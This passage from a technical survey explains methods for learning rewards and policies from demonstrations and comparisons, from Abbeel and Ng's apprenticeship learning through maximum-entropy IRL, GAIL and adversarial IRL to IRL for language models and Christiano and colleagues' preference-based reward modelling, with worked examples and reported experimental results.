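The policy's expected return is then $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Under this assumption, the policy can match the driver's expected return by matching a few averages, without matching the driver's whole occupancy measure (the frequency of every state and action).

Suppose a demonstrator drives fast 60% of the time and bumps the kerb 10% of the time. (These shares are the feature expectations multiplied by $1-\gamma$.) If the reward weights are 0.5 for speed and −0.5 for bumps, the demonstrator earns 0.25 per step. If the driver instead dislikes speed (−0.2) and enjoys bumps (0.8), the same driving earns −0.04. Any other policy with the same two percentages earns the same reward as the demonstrator under every possible pair of weights, so the learner can match the demonstrator's reward without knowing which pair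 is right.

Near misses cost little. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the copy's return differs from the demonstrator's by no more than the straight-line distance between their feature expectations, $\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2$, where $\mu_E$ belongs to the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces this distance as follows:

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick a random policy and calculate its feature expectations.
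2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose the random policy drives fast 30% of the time and bumps the kerb 40% of the time. Step 2 rewards speed and penalises bumps with equal weight, and the best policy for that reward drives fast 90% of the time and bumps the kerb 5% of the time. Most passengers would prefer that to the demonstrator's driving. But on the next pass, the widest margin comes from weights of about −0.50 on speed and −0.86 on bumps. The algorithm now penalises speed because its last policy was faster than the demonstrator, so the next policy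 will slow down.

The weights guide the search, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the "reward" as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the attempts so far. The reinforcement learning step then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the demonstrator.

When the search stops, the designer has a collection of policies. A computer can calculate the mixture whose averages come closest to the demonstrator's, and the car then draws one policy at random at the start of each trip. This mixture earns within $\epsilon$ of what the demonstrator earns. Alternatively, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one. At least one falls short of the demonstrator by no more than $\epsilon$, and a designer who spotted the policy with 90% and 5% could keep it. The improvement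 would then come from the designer's judgement of finished behaviour, not from the demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the search always ends, and that with $k$ features it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With 15 features and a discount of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. Coming within 1 of the demonstrator with 95% confidence would take about 19,200 demonstrations by this formula. It covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer.

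The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with a direct copier that repeated the demonstrator's action in any square it had seen and moved at random elsewhere. Their algorithm approached the demonstrator's return after a few demonstrations, while the copier needed many more. This fits the idea that rewards can be described more briefly than policies, since the task takes 64 weights to describe but a policy has to specify an action for each of 16,384 squares. However, the algorithm also had the region boundaries and an exact model of how moves work. Two other copiers also used the regions, but they applied the same rule for choosing actions throughout each one. They never reached the demonstrator's level because good routes require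 different moves within a region.

For the second experiment, either Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed 56 miles an hour on a motorway where all other traffic was slower. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. It ran for 30 rounds, and then Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection.

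The copies reproduced every style recognisably. The nice driver never collided, and its copy was in a collision 0.01% of the time. The nasty driver was in a collision 11.7% of the time, and its copy 13.3%. The reward weights behind the chosen policies mostly made sense too, with −0.08 on collisions for the nice style and 0.23 for the nasty one. The match was less close in places. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of its time in the middle lane and 47% in the right, while its copy spent 32% in the middle and 58% in the right. Nobody had specified a true reward, so Abbeel and Ng couldn't measure whether the copies earned as much reward as the driver.

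All of this depends on the list of features. If the demonstrator also slowed down near schools and no feature recorded it, a policy could match the 60% and 10% figures exactly while speeding past every school. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loss is proportional to the part of the reward that the features miss, so their result is reassuring only if that part is small. Later researchers replaced the hand-written list with neural networks.

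### When the designer knows what is good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice, which is guaranteed a return close to the demonstrator's, does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". An algorithm that matches a bad driver's averages will also reproduce the driver's collisions.

If a demonstrator is fast 60% of the time and bumps the kerb 10% of the time, a measure of distance from the demonstrator rates a policy with 70% and 5% as exactly as wrong as one with 50% and 15%. But a designer usually knows that speed is good and bumps are bad, even without knowing how to trade one off against the other. If the reward gives speed a weight of $a$ and bumps a penalty of $b$, with neither negative, the 70% policy scores $0.10a+0.05b$ more than the demonstrator. That is an improvement for every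 allowed reward except the one where both weights are zero. By contrast, a policy with 80% and 15% does worse than the demonstrator whenever $b$ is more than four times $a$.

Syed and Schapire turned this reasoning into a game. They define the features so that more of each is better, for example by counting time clear of the kerb (90% for the demonstrator) instead of bumps. The apprentice chooses a policy $\psi$, possibly a random mixture. An opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst next to the demonstrator, subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to 1. The apprentice's best guaranteed lead is

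$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The opponent responds to the 70% policy by putting all the weight on the kerb, where the lead is only 0.05. The apprentice can do better by mixing policies. Suppose a second, careful policy is fast 55% of the time and never bumps the kerb. If the car uses the careful policy on a quarter of trips and the 70% policy on the rest, the lead is 0.0625 on both features, so the opponent can't lower it by changing the weights.

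The apprentice's guaranteed lead over the demonstrator is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The apprentice can then pick an optimal policy for those weights, and no demonstrator can beat an optimal policy.

To find a good mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy with the demonstrator on each feature. It then shrinks every weight, most of all where the policy did best relative to the demonstrator, so the next round concentrates on the features where the policy lagged. The final mixture gives equal probability to the policies from all the rounds. With high probability, it earns at least the demonstrator's return plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The number of rounds needed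 grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested their game-theoretic algorithm against Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast but collided 0.5 times a second. The other demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit things, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road incidents a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced those numbers exactly, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

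When this apprentice beat the bad driver, the improvement came from the designer, who had told it which features were good. Syed and Schapire also ran their algorithm with no demonstrator, and it again drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. There is no sign in the reported results that the apprentice learned anything from the bad driver.

Syed and Schapire make the same point mathematically. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the opponent in the 70% example can choose a reward for slowness, under which the demonstrator scores higher. The guaranteed lead $v^*$ then drops to zero, and the algorithm goes back to copying the demonstrator.

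### Allowing for imperfect drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many mixtures of policies match the same averages and that Abbeel and Ng gave no way to choose among them. For example, a car that drives fast all day on 60% of days and slowly on the rest matches the average of a demonstrator who drives fast 60% of the time on every trip, although it never drives like the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues also wanted a method that tolerated imperfect behaviour. The earlier margin methods worked poorly when no single reward made the demonstrations look both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

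Their solution was to choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy is the standard measure of spread, and maximising it avoids adding preferences that the data doesn't support. When actions have predictable results, the distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

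where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along trajectory $\zeta$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. This is the exponential rule that Jeon, Milli and Dragan later used for comparisons and written rewards as well.

Training raises the probability of the recorded trajectories. The gradient of their average log-probability, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is the difference between two sets of averages:

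$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta.$$

The first term is the demonstrator's average feature total and the second is the model's. Suppose three routes lead to the station, with zero, one and two hard left turns, and a driver averages 0.4 hard left turns per trip. At $\theta=0$ the model treats the routes as equally likely and expects 1 turn. The gradient is −0.6, so the weight on turns should fall. It settles at about −1.06, where the routes have probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8% and the expected number of turns is 0.4. The gradient is then zero and the averages match, so a policy that follows this distribution does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, which is the same guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's.

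A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often drivers would use each road under the model. When chance affects where actions lead, the exact calculation becomes impractical, so the researchers use an approximation that assumes chance has little influence on behaviour.

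The researchers tried the method on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns.

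Each model had to predict the driver's route from the trip's start and destination. The table compares the maximum-entropy model with a fastest-route rule, a margin-based method, and an "action-based" model that applies the exponential rule to each turn instead of to whole routes.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
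| Margin-based | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was modest but statistically significant on every measure. Using the action-based model's weights to find the best-scoring route, instead of taking its most likely one, narrowed the gap to about one point on the distance measure. The models differed more in the probabilities they assigned. The maximum-entropy model typically gave a driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did.

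Ziebart and colleagues describe a flaw in action-based models, which assign probability one turn at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, but the first two share their opening stretch. An action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the third route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model assigns probability to whole routes, so each gets a third.

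The taxi experiment is good evidence for the founders' claim that rewards are compact and portable. Weights on 22 road features, learned from fewer than 2,000 trips, predicted thousands of other trips around Pittsburgh. The experiment didn't test whether the weights would work elsewhere, or whether the model could find better routes than the drivers did.

To outperform the driver, someone would have to give the inferred weights to a planner and have it find the best route instead of a typical one. In the station example, a planner with a weight of −1.06 on hard left turns would always take the route with none, while the driver averaged 0.4 per trip. This would be an improvement if the driver's extra turns were mistakes, but the driver may have made them to avoid a school crossing that no feature recorded, in which case the planner would drive through it on every trip. The machine can't distinguish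 these cases without a model of how people make mistakes, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later argued that behaviour alone can't supply one.

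## The case for matching behaviour as a whole

By 2016, roboticists had good reasons to dislike both existing ways of learning from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning fits one decision at a time, so its errors compound and it usually needs a lot of data. Inverse reinforcement learning scores whole trajectories, which avoids compounding errors, but the older algorithms had to find the best behaviour again after every adjustment to the reward. This is manageable on a grid or a road map, but finding even one good policy is hard for a robot arm whose physics nobody has modelled.

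### Learning the cost during practice

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) They replaced the hand-written features with a neural network $c_\theta$ that scores the robot's state directly. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\int \exp(-c_\theta(\tau))\,d\tau .$$

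The first term lowers the cost of the $N$ demonstrations, and the second raises the cost of everything else. The trouble is that $Z$ covers every trajectory the robot could perform. Finn and colleagues estimated it from $M$ sampled trajectories:

$$Z\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the sampler produces trajectory $\tau_j$, and dividing by it corrects for the sampler's habits.

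The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the sampler. In the station example, the three routes have costs of 0, 1.06 and 2.12, so $Z$ is 1.47. If the sampler picks a route at random, a single sample gives an estimate of 3.00, 1.04 or 0.36. If it picks routes with the model's own probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8%, every sample gives 1.47. The best sampler is therefore a policy that already does well under the current cost, and reinforcement learning can supply one.

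The algorithm runs the robot's current controller a few times and adds those attempts to a pool. It then uses the pool and the demonstrations to update the cost function, improves the controller a little under the new cost function, and repeats. Because a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in many useless ways, Finn and colleagues also penalised cost functions whose values change abruptly along a trajectory or don't decrease as a demonstration nears its goal.

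The researchers tested the method on a PR2 robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task from people who moved the arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to slide a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack. When the researchers wrote the cost function themselves, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. With the learned cost function, it succeeded every time after 90 practice attempts. In the other task, it had to locate a cup by camera and pour almonds into it, and it succeeded 84.7% of the time. An earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler succeeded 0% of the time on the plate task and 10% on the pouring task.

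The cost functions that Finn and colleagues learned worked less well when reused. With the cup in a new position, a controller trained from scratch on the finished pouring cost function succeeded only 34% of the time. The 84.7% success rate came from continuing to learn the cost function and the controller together in the new position. They concluded that for complex skills the learned cost function tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the controller and discard the cost function.

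### What inverse reinforcement learning produces

Learning a cost seems wasteful if it will then be discarded. Ho and Ermon made this objection in the paper that introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. They asked what policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the form of the cost, then running reinforcement learning on the learned cost.

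In their version, the inverse step chooses the cost $c$ that maximises

$$-\psi(c)+\Big(\min_{\pi}\,-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $H$ measures how random a policy's actions are, and $\psi$ is a penalty that discourages some cost functions. In words, it looks for a cost under which the demonstrator does well and every other policy does badly. Ho and Ermon proved that reinforcement learning on this cost gives

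$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_{c}\Big[\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big].$$

The two $\rho$ terms are the policies' occupancy measures, and $\psi^*$ measures the gap between them. The procedure therefore amounts to matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the penalty on costs determines how to measure the gap.

If $\psi$ is constant, the match is exact. When the learner visits "bend, right" more often than the demonstrator does, the inverse step can keep raising the cost of that pair until the learner visits it less, and it can likewise lower the cost of any pair the learner visits too rarely. The costs stop changing only when all the frequencies agree.

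Exact matching is impractical with a real recording, though, because a few hundred recorded moments leave almost every state-action pair in a large environment with a frequency of zero, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. The feature-based methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire correspond to a penalty that permits only cost functions that are weighted sums of a few features. This scales well but limits what the learner can copy. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty between these extremes. It permits any negative cost function and measures the mismatch as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Up to a constant, this divergence is also the best score a classifier can achieve at telling the two distributions apart, so a trained classifier can estimate it.

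### The game between policy and classifier

GAIL trains a policy $\pi$ and a classifier $D$ against each other on the objective

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The classifier should output a number near 1 for the learner's behaviour and near 0 for the demonstrator's. Researchers had already used this kind of contest to generate realistic images, in systems called generative adversarial networks. The training loop has three steps:

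1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly so that it better separates this recording from the demonstrations.
3. Treat $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward and take one reinforcement learning step, then return to step 1.

For step 3, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. GAIL does not have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem before each classifier update.

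The classifier's ideal output shows what this reward encourages. A pair that the learner visits at rate $\rho_\pi$ and the demonstrator at rate $\rho_E$ contributes $\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_E\log(1-D)$ to the classifier's score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal output, $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$.

| Learner's rate | Demonstrator's rate | Ideal output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
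| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gets the most reward for behaviour that it produces less often than the demonstrator does. It shifts towards that behaviour until the rates match. Every pair then gives a reward of 0.69, so the learner can't increase its reward by shifting further.

The last row matters most for outdoing the demonstrator. Suppose the driver always brakes before the third bend, and the car discovers by chance that it can take the bend safely at full speed. The driver never did this, so the ideal output is 1 and the reward is 0, the lowest possible and the same as for an undemonstrated swerve into the gravel. More training removes the improvement. A real classifier is a network that generalises from nearby examples, so the faster line might earn some reward, but only for resembling the driver's, because the reward doesn't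 depend on lap time.

### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. The demonstrations came from policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward, not from people, and each contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for some of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL |
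|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant (four legs) | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
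| Reacher (arm) | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, often from a few hundred recorded moments. Because it practises in the environment, it gets a low reward when its own errors take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, a correction that cloning lacks. The exception was Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. Cloning did better there, and with four demonstrations GAIL did worse than random actions, which averaged −43. Errors may have too little time to compound in such a simple movement for practice to help much.

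Some of the copies beat their demonstrator's average return. The humanoid trained on 240 demonstrations beat it by 8%, and its returns had a standard deviation of 61, compared with 1,751 for the demonstrator's. This is probably because the demonstrator had occasional bad runs and the copy didn't.

These results are strong evidence that GAIL needs few demonstrations, but weaker evidence about copying people. The demonstrations came from a trained policy, which responds only to the state that the learner also receives, whereas a person may act on something the recording omits. The scores for the larger bodies also seem to come from one trained policy per entry, so chance affects them. For example, cloning scored 5,947 on a two-legged walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18.

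GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. The half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant each took 25 million steps in the simulator, and the humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon said this was comparable to what TRPO had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. A physical robot acting 20 times a second would have to move continuously for about two weeks to take 25 million steps. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten the process.

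Training can also fail if the classifier improves much faster than the learner. The classifier then outputs nearly 1 for everything the learner does, so every action gets a reward of about 0 and the rewards don't indicate which changes would help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists other problems familiar from generative adversarial networks. The alternating updates may never converge, may settle on a poor solution, or may produce a policy that reproduces only part of the range of demonstrated behaviour.

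### A reward that survives a change of body

A perfectly trained GAIL classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it contains no reward that anyone could use elsewhere. For this reason Osa and colleagues don't count GAIL as fully an inverse reinforcement learning method. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the contest and also get a reusable reward out of it. They gave the classifier a fixed form, with outputs near 1 now meaning the demonstrator:

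$$D=\frac{\exp f}{\exp f+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The learner's policy already gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the networks only have to learn $f$. When the learner matches the demonstrator and $D$ is 1/2, $\exp f$ must equal the demonstrator's action probability. If the driver steers left at a bend with probability 0.8, $f$ equals $\log 0.8$, or about −0.22.

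As Kang points out, this adds no new information, since cloning also estimates the log-probabilities of actions. The hope lies in splitting $f$ into a reward $g$ for being in a state and a term $h$ for how promising the state is. But Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward doesn't change the best policy for any function $\Phi$. It is therefore impossible to tell from demonstrations alone whether a driver steers left because steering left is good in itself or because of where it leads.

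The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the car so that turning the wheel left sends it right. The car can still learn to drive from a reward for being on the road, but a reward that credits "steer left" for where it used to lead will now send the car into the gravel. Fu and colleagues therefore let $g$ depend only on the state. They proved that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant, but the conditions are demanding: the true reward must also depend only on the state, actions must have predictable results, the states must be sufficiently interconnected, and training must reach its ideal end point. Kang shows that if any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

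Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one setting and training a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, they moved the opening in the wall from one side to the other. The agent reached the goal consistently only when the learned reward depended on state alone. With rewards that depended on actions, it went back along the old route, which was now blocked. The researchers also disabled and shrank two of a simulated ant's legs. Trained on the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. The policy that GAIL had trained on the intact ant scored −59. The learned reward therefore transferred, though the ant scored less than half of the 316 it achieved when trained on the true reward.

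When the environment didn't change, GAIL and the unrestricted version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored about the same. The state-only version did worse, scoring 892 on the half-cheetah compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version, possibly because a reward that ignores actions can't penalise effort. The demonstrators were again trained agents.

### Demonstrations for language models

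Most fine-tuning of language models on human-written answers is behavioural cloning, so the same alternatives apply. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) proposed using them to align models from demonstrations instead of comparisons. One motive, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is that comparisons can be noisy, ambiguous and expensive, and sharing data with the people who make them can raise privacy concerns. Practice is also easier with text than in robotics, because the result of adding a token is always known and mistakes cause no physical damage.

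*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared cloning with two inverse methods, GAIL and the non-adversarial IQ-Learn, on Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models. On T5, the inverse methods brought small gains, clearest on mathematics problems. Across the experiments, they performed as well as cloning or better and produced more varied answers. The team had to start GAIL from a cloned model and add the cloning loss to its objective to keep it stable.

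They also rewrote IQ-Learn so that its loss for each token is the cloning loss plus a penalty:

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2 .$$

Here $v$ estimates how promising the text is so far. The penalty ties each token's probability to the change in that estimate, so training takes account of later tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary cloning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that for text without discounting, under standard assumptions, cloning is equivalent to optimising a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective. It also shows how to extract a token-by-token reward from a model that has only had ordinary fine-tuning. Copying actions and inferring rewards are therefore less distinct for language models than the robotics literature suggests.

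Other teams kept the classifier. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small one to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses using a short list of response features, which makes the reward readable. The method improved both untuned models and models that had already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a way to learn reasoning from expert demonstrations without a program that checks answers. It uses a single model as both writer and critic, but was less accurate than training with such a checker. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines learning from demonstrations with a correctness check, on the grounds that the check alone leaves much of an answer's quality unconstrained.

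The most striking results come from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026). The generator writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A second language model, the judge, receives only the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the generator's reward. To keep the two models balanced, the team skipped the judge's updates when the judge became too accurate. In the last experiment, they also mixed in old answers and changed the judge's scoring gradually.

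The researchers tried this on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code that reach a target number, and converting chemical notation into formulas. With a capable enough judge and enough training, the method matched reinforcement learning with an exact checker. On the expression task, cloning the reference answers reached about 45%, while the run with the largest judge overtook training with the exact checker after 4,000 steps. The references contained no reasoning, so the generator had to learn how to reach the answers itself. Training a model to match results without specifying the method can evidently teach it skills that nobody demonstrated.

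Those tasks suit imitation unusually well because every reference answer is correct and can't be improved. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. Human scientists and a panel of language models found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. A grant abstract can be better than the reference, but the reward discourages this because a proposal noticeably better than the funded ones would be easier for the judge to spot.

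## The case for asking people to compare instead of demonstrate

Most people can tell whether a one-legged robot has done a backflip, but hardly anyone could make it do one by controlling its joints. Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 method for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, and they wanted it to work with teachers who had no special skills. Imitation can't start until someone is able to record the task being done reasonably well. In their method, a person instead watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one.

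### Earlier work with human judges

Knox and Stone (2009) had already argued for teaching by judging in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They pointed out that a robot may have more motors than anyone can operate through a simple interface, and that only an expert can control some machines, such as simulated helicopters. A person who can't demonstrate a task can still signal "good" or "bad" while the agent attempts it. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's response to each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted response. The agent doesn't add up future rewards, because they assume that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term effects.

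Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *APRIL* (2012) with robot swarms in mind, where the designer wants a certain behavior from the whole swarm but doesn't know what each robot should do. Such a designer can hardly write a reward or give a demonstration, but can rank each new attempt against the best one so far. On two small simulated problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to produce a competent policy. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons between pairs of short clips, which they thought people would find easier to assess than whole attempts. They didn't test this on people, because a program that knew the target policy answered the questions.

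Leike and colleagues argue that judging single actions, as TAMER's trainers do, limits the agent's ingenuity because the trainer has to know which actions lead to success. Demonstrators have to know this too. In reward modelling, people judge outcomes and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions produced them. Leike and colleagues cite a creative move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A trainer scoring each move would probably have marked it down, but a judge looking only at the result would not have.

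Still, even TAMER's kind of feedback can produce an agent that beats its trainer. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a version of the system with a deep network on the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes. Several reinforcement learning systems had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The Deep TAMER agents did better, and often outscored their trainers. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the trainer's skill at the task doesn't cap the agent's performance. Bowling fits this conclusion well because even a poor player can see how many pins fell.

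Leike and colleagues argue that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and they give two examples. Writing an excellent research paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, while reviewers routinely assess one with much less effort. In computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution really is harder than checking one for a large class of problems. The analogy is only suggestive, since reviewers have no procedure that is guaranteed to catch a bad paper.

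### Four objections to imitation

Leike and colleagues list four reasons to doubt that imitation will be competitive in the long run. The simplest is that demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, whereas non-experts can often give feedback.

Another concern is thinking that leaves no trace in a person's actions. A mathematician might solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one from another field. A recording of what the mathematician typed would contain the solution but not the resemblance, and a network trained on the recording might never learn to look for such resemblances.

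Leike and colleagues give one reply later in the same paper. People can write down their reasoning, including steps they would normally take in their heads, and a model can learn from what they write. Their example is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might split this into the population, the number of pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. With made-up answers of six million people, one pineapple each and one week, the estimate is about 115,000. A model trained on many such records would learn to split questions up and combine the answers. Its developers could then run many copies of it at high speed, search its reasoning for inconsistencies, or train a second model to predict the final answer without the intermediate steps.

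Leike and colleagues weren't sure that this would be economical compared with reward modelling. It also can't capture intuitions that the expert can't put into words. But a model may not need to follow the expert's reasoning to reach the answer. Bou and colleagues' models, for instance, learned to reach correct answers from references that contained no reasoning. Experts' unstated reasoning now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2018, at least where the demonstrations include reliable answers.

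Leike and colleagues also object that imitation is limited, because a useful agent has to behave well in situations that nobody demonstrated. They suggest that a learned reward might carry over to these situations more easily than learned behaviour does. Like Russell's argument for inferred rewards, this depends on having the right reward, and a reward model trained on a limited set of clips may be wrong in new situations too.

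The last objection is the demonstrator ceiling, meaning that even a perfect imitator does only as well as its source. Leike and colleagues allowed that an imitator can exceed human performance by acting faster or smoothing out human inconsistency. They also thought imitators might serve as research assistants that help develop better methods.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

Christiano and colleagues' system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model $\hat r$. It runs three processes at once:

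1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that $\hat r$ predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat r$ to fit all the answers so far, apart from the "can't tell" ones, which the software discards.

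The reward model scores single moments, but people judge whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and assume that the chance of preferring a clip grows exponentially with its total. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, made up of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$,

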